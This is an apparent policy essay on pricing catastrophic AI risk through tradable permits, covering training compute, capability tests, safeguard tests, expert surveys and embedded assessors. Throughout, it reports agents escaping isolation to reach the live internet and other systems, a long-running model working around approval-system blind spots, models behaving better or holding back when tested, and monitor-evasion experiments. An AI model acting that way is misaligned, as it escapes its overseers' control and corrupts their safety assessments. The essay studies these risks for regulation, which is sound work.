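OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, this time in a training run. An agent meant to search a stored copy of the web reached the live internet and accessed a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, had assumed the model could not do this. The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other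 training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools.

The wider pause came about five days after the incident. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer, and that the company expects to have to pause again as AI develops. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that in late October the company announced it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use, with no internet access for the training of its most advanced models.

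Other developers had such problems too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic gained unauthorized access to systems during testing, after someone mistakenly gave them internet access. Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked another organization's system because an independent testing company had set up a test incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Meta's permits would have had to cover its contractor's mistake, which raises a question of liability.

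These incidents help assessors estimate how often containment fails, which is only one part of the probability of a catastrophe. The chance that testing causes a catastrophe is the chance that containment fails multiplied by the chance that a failure becomes a catastrophe. Suppose assessors think that one failure in 100,000 would become a catastrophe. If they expect containment to fail once in a hundred years, the developer owes a tenth of a permit a year. If they expect one failure a year, it owes ten. After a summer in which three large developers disclosed failures, one a year looks more realistic. The figure of one in 100,000 is still a guess, and the chance probably rises as models become more capable.

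### Stored weights and internal use

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without the developer's monitoring or filters, and can train away any remaining safeguards. This risk starts when the developer saves the first capable version and lasts as long as the file exists and is worth stealing, even if the developer never uses the model.

The same kind of multiplication gives the number of permits needed to cover the risk of theft. If the chance of theft is one in 1,000 each month, and a stolen copy has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, storing the model requires one permit a month. Better security would reduce that number, and deleting the weights would reduce it to zero unless someone had already taken a copy.

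Internal use adds to the risk because staff connect the model to code, company documents and computing power, and often give it longer tasks than a test would include. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in July 2026, limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks produced kinds of failure that the company's tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI explains that each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to a result people would not have approved. A model that works for long periods can also learn where an approval system has blind spots and work around it. OpenAI paused internal use and built new tests from the failures.

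Developers also use their models to help build the next ones, and a model that writes training code or grades its successor's answers could introduce faults that staff do not notice. If these faults make the successor more dangerous, the permits for using it should cover the added danger, as long as the assessors measure it correctly. But if the older model also helped to run the safety tests, the assessors may underestimate the danger. The older model's permits therefore have to cover the chance that it spoils the assessment of its successor. That chance would be hard to estimate, and no pollution market has had to deal with anything similar.

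### Release and later changes

Releasing a model gives strangers access to it, including some who want to do harm, and the harm they could do depends on the model's abilities. OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. In *Path to Astra*, the company says that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards before release.

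Safeguards on a service reduce misuse but do not end it. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found ways to bypass the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for harmful requests in general. A developer that runs the service itself can respond by closing accounts, tightening filters or withdrawing the model. It may have less control if other companies host the model or build it into their own products.

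Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer can no longer do any of this. Anyone can copy the weights, run the model without monitoring and remove its safeguards with a little more training.

A developer can also raise the risk of an existing model by weakening its safeguards. In the July tests, for example, OpenAI ran models with reduced protection without training new ones. Such an update raises the risk of whatever the developer is already doing with the model, whether testing it, using it internally or selling access to it.

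### One-off, continuing and permanent risk

A permit market has to require permits for all these dangers, but they build up over time in different ways. The risk is one-off if it comes from an event with a planned end, such as a test. It is continuing if it builds up for as long as someone stores or uses the model, and the developer can end it by stopping. It is permanent if the developer cannot end it after taking the step that creates it.

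| Route to catastrophe | When the risk starts | What ends it | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control in a test or training run | The model first gets tools | The end of the test or run | One-off |
| Theft of weights | The developer saves a capable version | Deleting every copy | Continuing until theft, then permanent |
| Internal use | Staff or software start using the model | Withdrawing the model | Continuing |
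| Flaws passed to a successor | The model works on the successor | Finding and removing the flaws | Continuing, and can outlast the older model |
| Misuse through a service | The service opens | Closing the service | Continuing |
| Misuse of open weights | The developer publishes the weights | Nothing the developer can do | Permanent |
| Weakened safeguards | The developer makes the change | Reversing it, if the developer still controls the model | The same as the use it affects |

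For a one-off risk, the developer can surrender all the permits it owes before the event. If assessors put the chance that a test leads to a catastrophe at three in a million, the developer can run the test after surrendering three permits. The estimate has to include what might happen afterward, because an agent that copied itself to computers elsewhere during the test would still be dangerous after testers closed the session.

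A continuing risk is a rate. If a service has a chance h of causing a catastrophe each month, the chance that it does so within T months is

1 − (1 − h)^T ≈ h × T

The approximation works because h is small. At a rate of two in a million a month, a year's service requires 24 permits. If the developer improves its filters after six months and halves the rate, the year requires 18. If it instead closes the service after six months, the year requires 12.

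A permanent risk also has a monthly rate, but the developer can no longer change it. Suppose the developer publishes the same model's weights and users remove the safeguards, which triples the rate to six in a million a month. If the rate then falls by 5% each month, as defenses improve and newer models make this one less useful, the total over all future months is 6 ÷ 0.05, or 120 permits. If it falls by only 2% a month, the total is 300. The developer has to surrender all the permits before publication, even though the number depends heavily on a guess about how fast the risk will fall far into the future.

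Collecting permits on the wrong schedule would weaken developers' incentives to reduce risk. If the regulator charged monthly for open weights, the developer would keep paying for a danger it could no longer reduce, and if it went bankrupt, the danger would continue with nobody paying. If the regulator instead charged for a service's whole expected life on the first day, the developer would save no permits by closing the service early or improving its filters, unless the regulator gave refunds.

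### Whether the danger begins with internal use

For years, safety testing concentrated on the weeks before a public release. METR argued against this in a January 2025 note, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Testing before release makes sense for products that mainly endanger their buyers. But a powerful model can do harm without any customers, because someone can steal it, employees can misuse it, or it can pursue goals its developer did not intend. If a company withholds a model it finds dangerous, the model still exists and the staff may still be using it.

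Later that year, Apollo Research, another AI safety group, added two scenarios in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. In the first, a company automates its own AI research, and its models improve faster than people can supervise them. In the second, a small group inside a company gains abilities that nobody outside knows about and uses them to take power. Neither scenario involves releasing a model, and secrecy makes both more dangerous.

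The argument for concentrating on release is that most misuse needs outside users. If one person in ten million would try to cause a catastrophe with a capable model, a developer with 5,000 staff would expect to employ 0.0005 such people, while a service with 500 million users would expect to have 50. Even if safeguards stopped 99% of those users' attempts, the remaining risk would be equivalent to that from 0.5 people without safeguards, a thousand times the figure for the staff. Companies also vet their employees and can monitor them more closely than their customers.

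The comparison leaves out some things that make insiders more dangerous. A hostile government can plant a spy, so staff are not a random sample of the public, and an employee may be able to use a version of the model without safeguards. These points narrow the gap but probably don't close it for misuse by individuals. Loss of control is different because it depends on what the model does, not on how many people use it, and the July agents did their damage with no outside users.

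The 2026 incidents therefore support METR and Apollo on loss of control, but provide almost no evidence about misuse. Whether most of the danger begins with internal use depends on which of these risks someone worries about more. A regulator doesn't have to settle that before choosing a point of obligation, because it can estimate the two risks separately. If a developer's internal use carries 15 chances in a million of loss of control and one in a million of misuse by staff, the developer owes 16 permits. Offering the model to the public might add another 40, mostly for misuse.

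Charging for internal use has a disadvantage that METR and Apollo's argument does not address. OpenAI discovered its model's failures on long tasks because a limited number of staff tried it before anyone else. If internal use were expensive, a developer might cut such trials short, and the public would be the first to encounter the failures. To avoid this, the regulator should charge in proportion to the scale of use, so that a two-week trial by twenty people costs far less than a year of running the company's software with the model.

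### Regulating development or deployment

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes how a government could use computing power to influence both the development and deployment of AI. Developers need chips to train and run models. Officials can detect, count or withhold chips, and a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones. A large training run is easier to target because it occupies many thousands of chips for weeks, whereas a finished model can run on far fewer.

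This argument is mainly about where a government can intervene, and it still holds for large training runs. But the division between development and deployment has become a poorer guide to when danger arises, because developers now give models tools and long tasks during training and use them internally before release. In 2024 it was still reasonable to think of development as making a model and deployment as letting it act.

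OpenAI's policies changed over 2026. In May, its *Frontier Governance Framework* covered released models, and covered internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. Its monitoring had concentrated on internal use and its most advanced training runs, and it extended that monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for its more capable models.

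In September, OpenAI went further. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. These documents would be due partway through training, after pre-training, and a regulator could ask for permits at the same time. OpenAI has had the best-known failures, so its policies may not reflect what other developers think. But it also has the most to lose from stricter rules on training, which makes its support for them more persuasive.

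OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers, though the figure varies a lot. If a regulator required permits for computing power and included what the monitors use, a developer that watched its models closely would owe more permits than one that did not.

### Hazard and exposure

Chemical safety regulators distinguish between a hazard, which is something's capacity to do harm, and exposure, which is the contact through which it does harm. A sealed tank of chlorine is a large hazard with almost no exposure. For an AI model, the hazard is what the model could do and how likely it is to do it. Exposure depends on the tools it has, the systems it can reach, the number of people who can use it, and how long they use it. A rough formula for each month is

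risk = hazard × exposure

The safeguards OpenAI describes fit this division. Alignment training makes a model less likely to act harmfully, which reduces the hazard. Security measures limit what the model can reach, which reduces exposure, and monitoring can shorten an exposure.

Suppose that an unrestricted model would have a 50 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe each month, and that each permit covers a one in a million chance. In an isolated training environment, exposure might be 2% of the unrestricted level, so the model would need one permit a month. Internal use with tools might raise exposure to 10%, or five permits, and a public service with good filters to 20%, or ten permits. The hazard is the same in all three settings. If the regulator charged for the hazard alone when training ended, the developer would owe the same amount whether it kept the model isolated or offered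 it to the public.

Multiplying hazard by exposure assumes that the two are independent, but with AI they are not. Chlorine cannot search for a way out of its tank, whereas the agents at OpenAI found gaps in their isolation, and a more capable model would probably find more. Suppose the next model has twice the hazard, 100 in a million, and is also better at escaping, so its exposure in the same training environment rises from 2% to 6%. Its risk during training is then six in a million a month, six times its predecessor's, so isolation that was adequate for one model may not be for the next.

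A developer should therefore owe permits whenever exposure begins or widens, in an amount that reflects both the hazard and the new exposure. Pre-training would require few permits, apart from those covering the risk of theft. The developer would first owe a substantial amount before reinforcement learning with tools, then more for tests with reduced safeguards, internal use, release, and any update that gave the model more tools or weaker protection. Because exposure from open weights can only widen, the developer would need permits for all future exposure at once.

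The disadvantage is that the first substantial payment comes before anyone has seen the finished model. Assessors would have to estimate the hazard from earlier models, the computing power the developer plans to use, and tests on a version that has not yet learned to use tools.

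## Checking what can be measured at each stage

Assessors cannot measure the probability of a catastrophe directly, so they have to infer it from what they can measure, which depends on the model's stage of development. Before training, the only thing to measure is the planned computing power. Later, assessors can test what the model can do, check how much people use it, and try to break its safeguards. They can ask experts for estimates at any stage.

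### Counting computing power

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to count the operations.

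The developer generally counts all the computing power that contributes to the model's abilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private training data. If a model writes 100 practice answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the computing power used to write all 100 counts. A developer that builds on an existing model's parameters also counts the computing power used to produce them. The annex leaves out tests, failed experiments, and research that only teaches staff more efficient methods. It also leaves out the training of helper models, such as one that grades answers during reinforcement learning, and of the "parent" model that a new model learns to imitate in distillation.

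The annex gives two formulas. The first uses the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they run, H is the most operations each chip can do per second, and U is the share of that maximum it achieves on average. If 20,000 chips with a maximum of 10^15 operations per second run for 60 days at 50%, the total is about 5.2 × 10^25. The second formula uses the model's design:

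C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6PD operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 4.5 × 10^25 operations. The formula overestimates the total for many newer models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

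The Commission accepts any method of estimating computing power, provided the developer believes the estimate is within 30% of the true figure. That is accurate enough to show that a model is five times over a threshold. The Commission also uses the estimate to decide when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it, and sets that limit at a third of the original computing power. But a 30% margin is too imprecise for billing. If each 10^24 operations required one permit, a developer that needed 130 permits could report needing 100 and stay within the margin.

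The developer has logs of the chip hours it uses for training. If it rents its chips, the cloud company also records those hours, and a regulator could compare the two records. If the developer uses its own data centers, there is no cloud company's record to compare. Either way, the figures are usually secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of commercially sensitive information that the company can't publish. But a developer can forecast how much compute it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test.

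### What the count misses

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. In its examples, a developer could use the same 10^24 operations to train a chess model, a weather-prediction model or a model that learns from a broad range of text, but probably only the text model would be a general-purpose model.

The count also becomes less informative as training methods improve. If developers needed only a third as much computing power each year to reach a given level of ability, a model that took 10^25 operations in the first year would take about 10^24 two years later, and a threshold fixed at 10^25 would miss it. Trout, whose proposal for charging developers in advance depends on computing power, would instead use "effective compute", which multiplies the operations by an efficiency factor that a government agency estimates. This would help only if the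 agency could keep up with improvements that developers often don't disclose.

Distillation creates a larger gap. If a developer spends 5 × 10^25 operations on a strong model and 2 × 10^24 on a smaller one that imitates it, the smaller model's count leaves out the 5 × 10^25. The count includes the computing power the strong model used to write the practice answers. However, the annex exempts generated data that is publicly accessible, so the developer could publish the answers and leave out that computing power too.

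Computing power used in post-training counts, but each operation counts the same whether the model is learning grammar or learning to use tools to break into computers. Computing power used in testing does not count. That is sensible, because otherwise a developer would save permits by testing less, but testing carries risks too, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

A developer can also get more out of a finished model by spending more computing power when using it, by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies and keeping the best result. If a model finds a working attack in 1% of its attempts and can check whether each one works, 500 independent attempts give it a 99% chance of finding at least one. The training count is the same for one attempt or 500. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter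 Wildeford, who says AI companies use their own models with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than the public does. This is a rough guess, but even a hundredfold difference would make internal use more dangerous than one would expect from the training count.

For reasons like these, Koessler and colleagues argue that computing power should be used to identify the models that need closer scrutiny, but not to decide which models are acceptable. A mistake in a first filter usually does little harm, because the worst result for a harmless model is an unnecessary inspection, but a mistake in a final decision could ban a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. They would mainly use tests of a model's abilities to decide when a developer must add safety measures, since abilities are a better guide to risk than computing power and easier to evaluate than risk itself. Risk estimates would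 help to set the levels of ability at which those measures are required. A company or regulator would choose an acceptable level of risk, work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high.

A permit market needs a numerical estimate of risk, so it would have to rely on such estimates more than they recommend. Their argument doesn't rule out a permit market, but it is a good reason to keep separate limits on dangerous abilities, so that a developer could not use a low estimate to get a dangerous model approved.

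### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Capability tests check whether a model can do things that would help cause a catastrophe, such as finding security flaws, assisting with a biological weapon or doing AI research without human help. Developers run many of these tests, while METR and government institutes run others. Testers can start as soon as a version of the model exists, but an early version may lack abilities the model will gain in post-training.

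METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A bill proportional to the time horizon could therefore have varied twelvefold. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and it had guessed how long people would take on many of the longest.

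Making harder tests is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. That could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

METR added harder tasks in November 2026, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one reason. Models are improving quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, which takes judgment, its staff found none of the tests useful. A cyberattack is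 like the tasks a computer can check, since it either works or fails. Other routes to catastrophe, such as planning a biological attack, may depend more on judgment, which tests measure less reliably.

A developer that wants a low score can give the model poor tools or too little time. An agent consists of a model and the software around it, called a harness. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warns that a weaker model with a better harness could outperform a stronger one, EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A test result therefore applies to one combination of model and harness, and anyone with access to the model might later build a better harness.

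The model's own behavior can also distort the result. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that AI systems can typically tell when they are being tested, and can and do behave better during tests. METR also warns that capable models may hold back on tests of their abilities, so a developer could get a low score without having cheated. METR is looking into highly realistic simulations, but does not know whether they are feasible. It is also exploring ways to detect when a model is considering that it is being tested, from its internal activity or written reasoning.

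### Volume of use

Volume of use can mean the number of users, the number of tokens or the hours that agents run. The developer's servers record it, and a cloud company that hosts the model may record it too. The records begin with internal use and don't cover open-weight models.

These figures can be very accurate, but they measure exposure, not hazard. An hour of homework help and an hour in which an agent edits the code for training the next model count the same in a total. Suppose assessors estimate the risk at 0.01 permits per million hours of public chat and 2 permits per million hours of internal agents with access to training code. A developer with 300 million hours of chat and 5 million hours of internal agents would owe 3 permits for the chat and 10 for the agents. Chat makes up 98% of the hours but 23% of the estimated risk. Charging by volume would need a different rate for each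 kind of use, and developers would want to label as much of their use as possible as the kind with the lowest rate. They could also choose a unit that lowers their total, for example by counting one agent that starts a hundred others as a single agent.

The volume of use is the closest equivalent in AI to a smokestack meter reading, because it can be recorded as use happens. But the regulator needs the permits before the risk arises, when it has only a forecast of that volume. It would have to limit how much use the permits cover, and the developer would need more permits before exceeding that limit.

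### Tests of safeguards

In a safeguard test, people or other AI models try to get past the filters, monitors and access limits, and testers record how often they succeed. The results help assessors estimate how much danger remains. METR has run experiments in which an agent works on an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another, and a second model tries to catch it. The detection rate depended on the relative strength of the two models, so a good result may no longer hold when the developer switches to a stronger agent.

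Suppose the risk would be 1,000 in a million without a monitor, and the monitor misses 3 of 300 staged attempts. A 1% miss rate leaves a risk of 10 in a million, or 10 permits. But with so few attempts, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%, or 2 to 29 permits. If the monitor had caught all 300 attempts, testers could be fairly confident only that it misses fewer than about 1%. To show that it misses fewer than one in a million, they would need about three million attempts without a miss.

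These calculations treat the staged attempts as a random sample of real ones, but a determined attacker looks for the weakness that testers overlooked. Developers also usually control the test, so a company could test with all its monitors running and later switch some off to save money. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Testing a filter does not show, for example, whether the company's monitors cover every deployment or how staff respond to a warning.

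### Thresholds instead of probabilities

To turn these measurements into a probability, an assessor would also have to estimate how often someone will attempt a catastrophe, how often a model will act against its developer's wishes, and how often either will succeed. No test measures these rates directly, so developers tend to report whether a model has crossed a threshold instead.

A threshold report can hide how close the result was. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, which METR read. The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97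 from one of the company's leading indicators.

If the regulator required 40 permits at a factor of 2 or more and none below that, a company at 1.97 would need no permits and one at 2.01 would need 40, although nobody could reliably measure the difference. Increasing the requirement gradually would avoid the jump, but the regulator would need to know the factor itself and would still have to convert a speed into a probability of catastrophe.

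Uncertainty remains even with better access to data. Mowshowitz reports that METR's later study put progress at Anthropic at about twice its earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. The range covers only the speed of research, and an estimate of the probability of catastrophe would be even more uncertain.

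### Pricing risk by surveying experts

Trout proposes a way to produce a number anyway. He starts from the US program in which the government covers some of the cost of an accident at a nuclear power plant in return for a fee from the operator. The fee was the plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed rate, so operators could not lower it by running a plant more safely. Trout wants a similar program for AI, but with a fee that reflects risk. Developers that train models above a certain effective compute would have to join and pay for each training run.

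A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts would be surveyed regularly, perhaps once a year, on how likely each one is. In Trout's sample question, experts are given an amount of computing power and estimate the chance of a particular disaster within a certain time. The answers would set the fees until the next survey. A permit market could use the probability directly, so an estimate of 15 in a million would mean 15 permits.

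Normally a regulator would reward forecasters whose predictions came true, but nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out who was right. Trout instead uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. The main part of the score for an answer is

score = ln(share of people who gave it ÷ share that people predicted)

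Suppose the experts choose between "above 10 in a million" and "below". If 40% answer "above" but the experts predicted on average that 25% would, everyone who answered "above" scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.47. The others score ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or about −0.22. The method rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted. Someone who believes the risk is high tends to take that belief as a sign that others share it, so they expect "above" to be more common than the group predicts. This makes honesty each expert's best strategy, as long as they expect enough other experts to be honest.

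Developers would take part because they know the most about their own models, but they also pay the fees, so they want low estimates. Trout suggests either making the survey's rewards large enough to outweigh this incentive or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Under the second option, a developer's answers would affect only its competitors' fees, and it would have no reason to lower those unless the developers had all agreed to lower one another's. He would fine developers heavily for such agreements, reward whistleblowers, and make sure that most of the experts are independent. He would also ban developers from running their own surveys of experts beforehand, because the method works only if people base their predictions on their own knowledge.

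The method could let developers report how dangerous they think a model is without revealing the secrets behind that judgment. But it rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so experts can score well by reporting a mistaken view if most of them share it. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The regulator also has to decide how to combine the experts' estimates. Suppose nine experts estimate the risk at 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 200 and 1,000 in a million. The developer would owe 10 permits if the regulator used the median and about 143 if it used the average. If the regulator trusts all nine equally, the average is the right estimate of the probability, but one expert's estimate then accounts for more than three-quarters of the permits owed.

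If the fee were based on effective compute, as Trout advises, two developers that used the same amount would also owe the same, even if one had much better safeguards. He mentions individualized fees, so the survey could cover each developer separately, but the experts would then need to know what happens inside each company.

### Assessors inside the companies

Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes reports that the six-person team has company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings, but it can require the team to remove certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs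 in those categories.

Earlier arrangements were more restrictive. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to block publication, although it redacted nothing. METR saw much more for its study of research speed, including data on pre-training and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, and test scores for internal models. It also interviewed staff. It could therefore combine measures of computing power with capability tests for models that the public had not seen. But Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers could not see much of the basis for METR's conclusions.

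On 16 November, OpenAI named four groups of assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The first assessments focus on training and internal use, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). METR is to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to versions of the model from different points in the run, records of what the model did, and the monitoring records. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help monitor training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months checking whether models try to get around human control during training, testing or internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December,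 of OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception.

These first assessments do not focus on public use or later updates, so OpenAI remains the main source on how much public use there is and how strong the safeguards on that use are.

Some researchers think the access is too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full report.

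A law could give a regulator the full reports, but other developers buying permits in the same market still could not check whether a rival's number was fair. A company that decides what assessors may see would also have a financial reason to withhold anything that might raise its bill. Anthropic has said it aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded assessors, including their funding and independence.

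Assessors can generally measure more as a model moves towards public use, until the developer publishes its weights.

| Stage | Training compute | Capability tests | Volume of use | Safeguard tests | Expert estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Forecast | Earlier models only | None | Security plans and earlier safeguards | Based on planned compute and earlier models |
| Pre-training | Running count | Early versions, mostly without tools | None | Security of the stored weights | Can draw on early test results |
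| Post-training and testing | Nearly complete, but excludes tests | Successive versions with tools | Size of the training and test runs | Isolation and monitoring | Can draw on incidents as well as tests |
| Internal use | Complete, but misses compute spent in use | The version that staff use | Developer's logs | Monitoring of staff and agents | Depend on access to company data |
| Public service | Complete, but misses compute spent in use | The released version | Logs of the developer and any host | Attempts by outsiders to get past filters | Can draw on evidence of misuse |
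| Open weights | Complete for the original model only | Anyone can test, including without safeguards | Unknown | Mostly how easily users can remove safeguards | Must cover all future use |
| Update | Extra training only, so none for new tools | Needs new tests | Logs, if the developer runs the model | Needs new tests | Need revising |

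## Charging permits for training runs

A charge on training has to rely on a rough estimate of risk, because so little can be measured before a run starts. Its advantages are that the regulator has few payers to deal with and collects payment before there is any model to steal or misuse. In the simplest version, the regulator collects permits before the run for everything the finished model might do over its life.

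### Drafting the rule

A regulator might write the rule in five clauses:

1. A run counts if its planned computing power is at least a tenth of the largest run so far. The total includes post-training and any other models the developer trained to help produce this one.
2. Before the run, the developer files a plan that covers the computing power, the abilities it expects, the intended uses and the safeguards. Independent assessors estimate the chance that the model will cause a catastrophe at any point in its life, and the developer must hold one permit for each chance in a million.
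3. The developer surrenders the permits in three installments: before pre-training, before reinforcement learning with tools, and at the end of post-training. The assessors update their estimate each time.
4. To use more computing power than planned, the developer must first get a new estimate and surrender the extra permits.
5. A developer that abandons a run and deletes the model's weights keeps the permits it has not yet surrendered.

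The first clause uses a moving threshold because a fixed one would soon cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26. A threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year. But as the threshold rises, a dangerous run can stop needing permits without becoming any safer. If the largest run grows from 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold rises from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26, and a run of 10^26 operations no longer needs permits.

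The scheme uses computing power only to identify which training runs need permits, and assessors decide how many each run needs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends a similar approach.

Suppose the assessors estimate a 70 in a million chance of catastrophe, and permits cost $1 million each. The developer surrenders 10 permits before pre-training, mainly to cover the risk that the weights are stolen. If it then abandons the run and deletes the weights, it can sell its other 60 permits for $60 million. If tests after pre-training raise the estimate to 110 in a million, it has to buy 40 more before it finishes the run.

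By then the developer would have spent perhaps $500 million on pre-training, so it would pay far more than $1 million a permit to save the run, and it would press the regulator to accept a lower estimate. The price could also change a lot between installments because runs are long. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, expects frontier runs to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which longer runs would make little economic sense. A regulator could avoid most of this by making developers hold enough permits at the start to cover the top of the assessors' range, and letting them sell the surplus as the range narrowed.

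Collecting all 70 permits before the run would be simpler, but the developer would then save none by stopping a run that looked worse than expected.

The fourth clause has a partial precedent in Europe. Under the European Commission's guidelines, reproduced in PPC Land (2025), developers should estimate their total training compute before a large pre-training run begins, and keep monitoring the total if the estimate falls below the threshold. A developer that learns it will cross the threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks. That is soon enough for a notice but too late for permits, because a cluster of 20,000 chips, each averaging 5 × 10^14 operations a second, completes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in two weeks, which is more than the threshold.

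### Christoph's risk-weighted permits

The closest published proposal is Christoph's, which appeared on the World Economic Forum's website in February 2026. A regulator would first define which training runs are high-stakes, using computing power and related signs of a model's abilities. It would then cap the total computing power available for those runs over some period and issue tradable permits in units of computing power. Independent evaluations would set a risk multiplier for each developer:

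permits owed = computing power × risk multiplier

A developer that showed stronger safeguards and a lower risk of misuse would get a smaller multiplier. Christoph gives no figures, but suppose one permit covers 10^24 operations and two developers each plan a run of 5 × 10^25. With a multiplier of 1, each would owe 50 permits. If evaluators gave the careful developer 0.6 and the careless one 1.4, they would owe 30 and 70. At $1 million a permit, the careless developer could save $40 million on its next run of the same size by earning the same multiplier as its rival.

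Christoph's permits cap risk only if the multiplier accurately measures risk per operation. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5, the industry could do twice as much training under the same cap. Doing so would leave total risk unchanged if the safeguards halved risk per operation, but would raise it by 60% if they cut risk per operation by only 20%.

Christoph relies on random audits and escalating penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion. A developer that hides a run needing 50 permits saves $50 million. If an audit has a one in five chance of finding the run, the penalty has to exceed $250 million to make hiding it unprofitable on average. The regulator could audit every run it knew about, since there would be only about 15 a year. Random audits make more sense for data centers that have reported nothing.

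Christoph concedes that computing power is not itself harm, and he wants permits to work alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. He acknowledges that he has not solved how the regulator would decide which runs are high-stakes, stop developers from splitting up their work to stay under a threshold, or keep the monitoring from turning into government surveillance of private research. He also expects early mistakes like those in the carbon markets.

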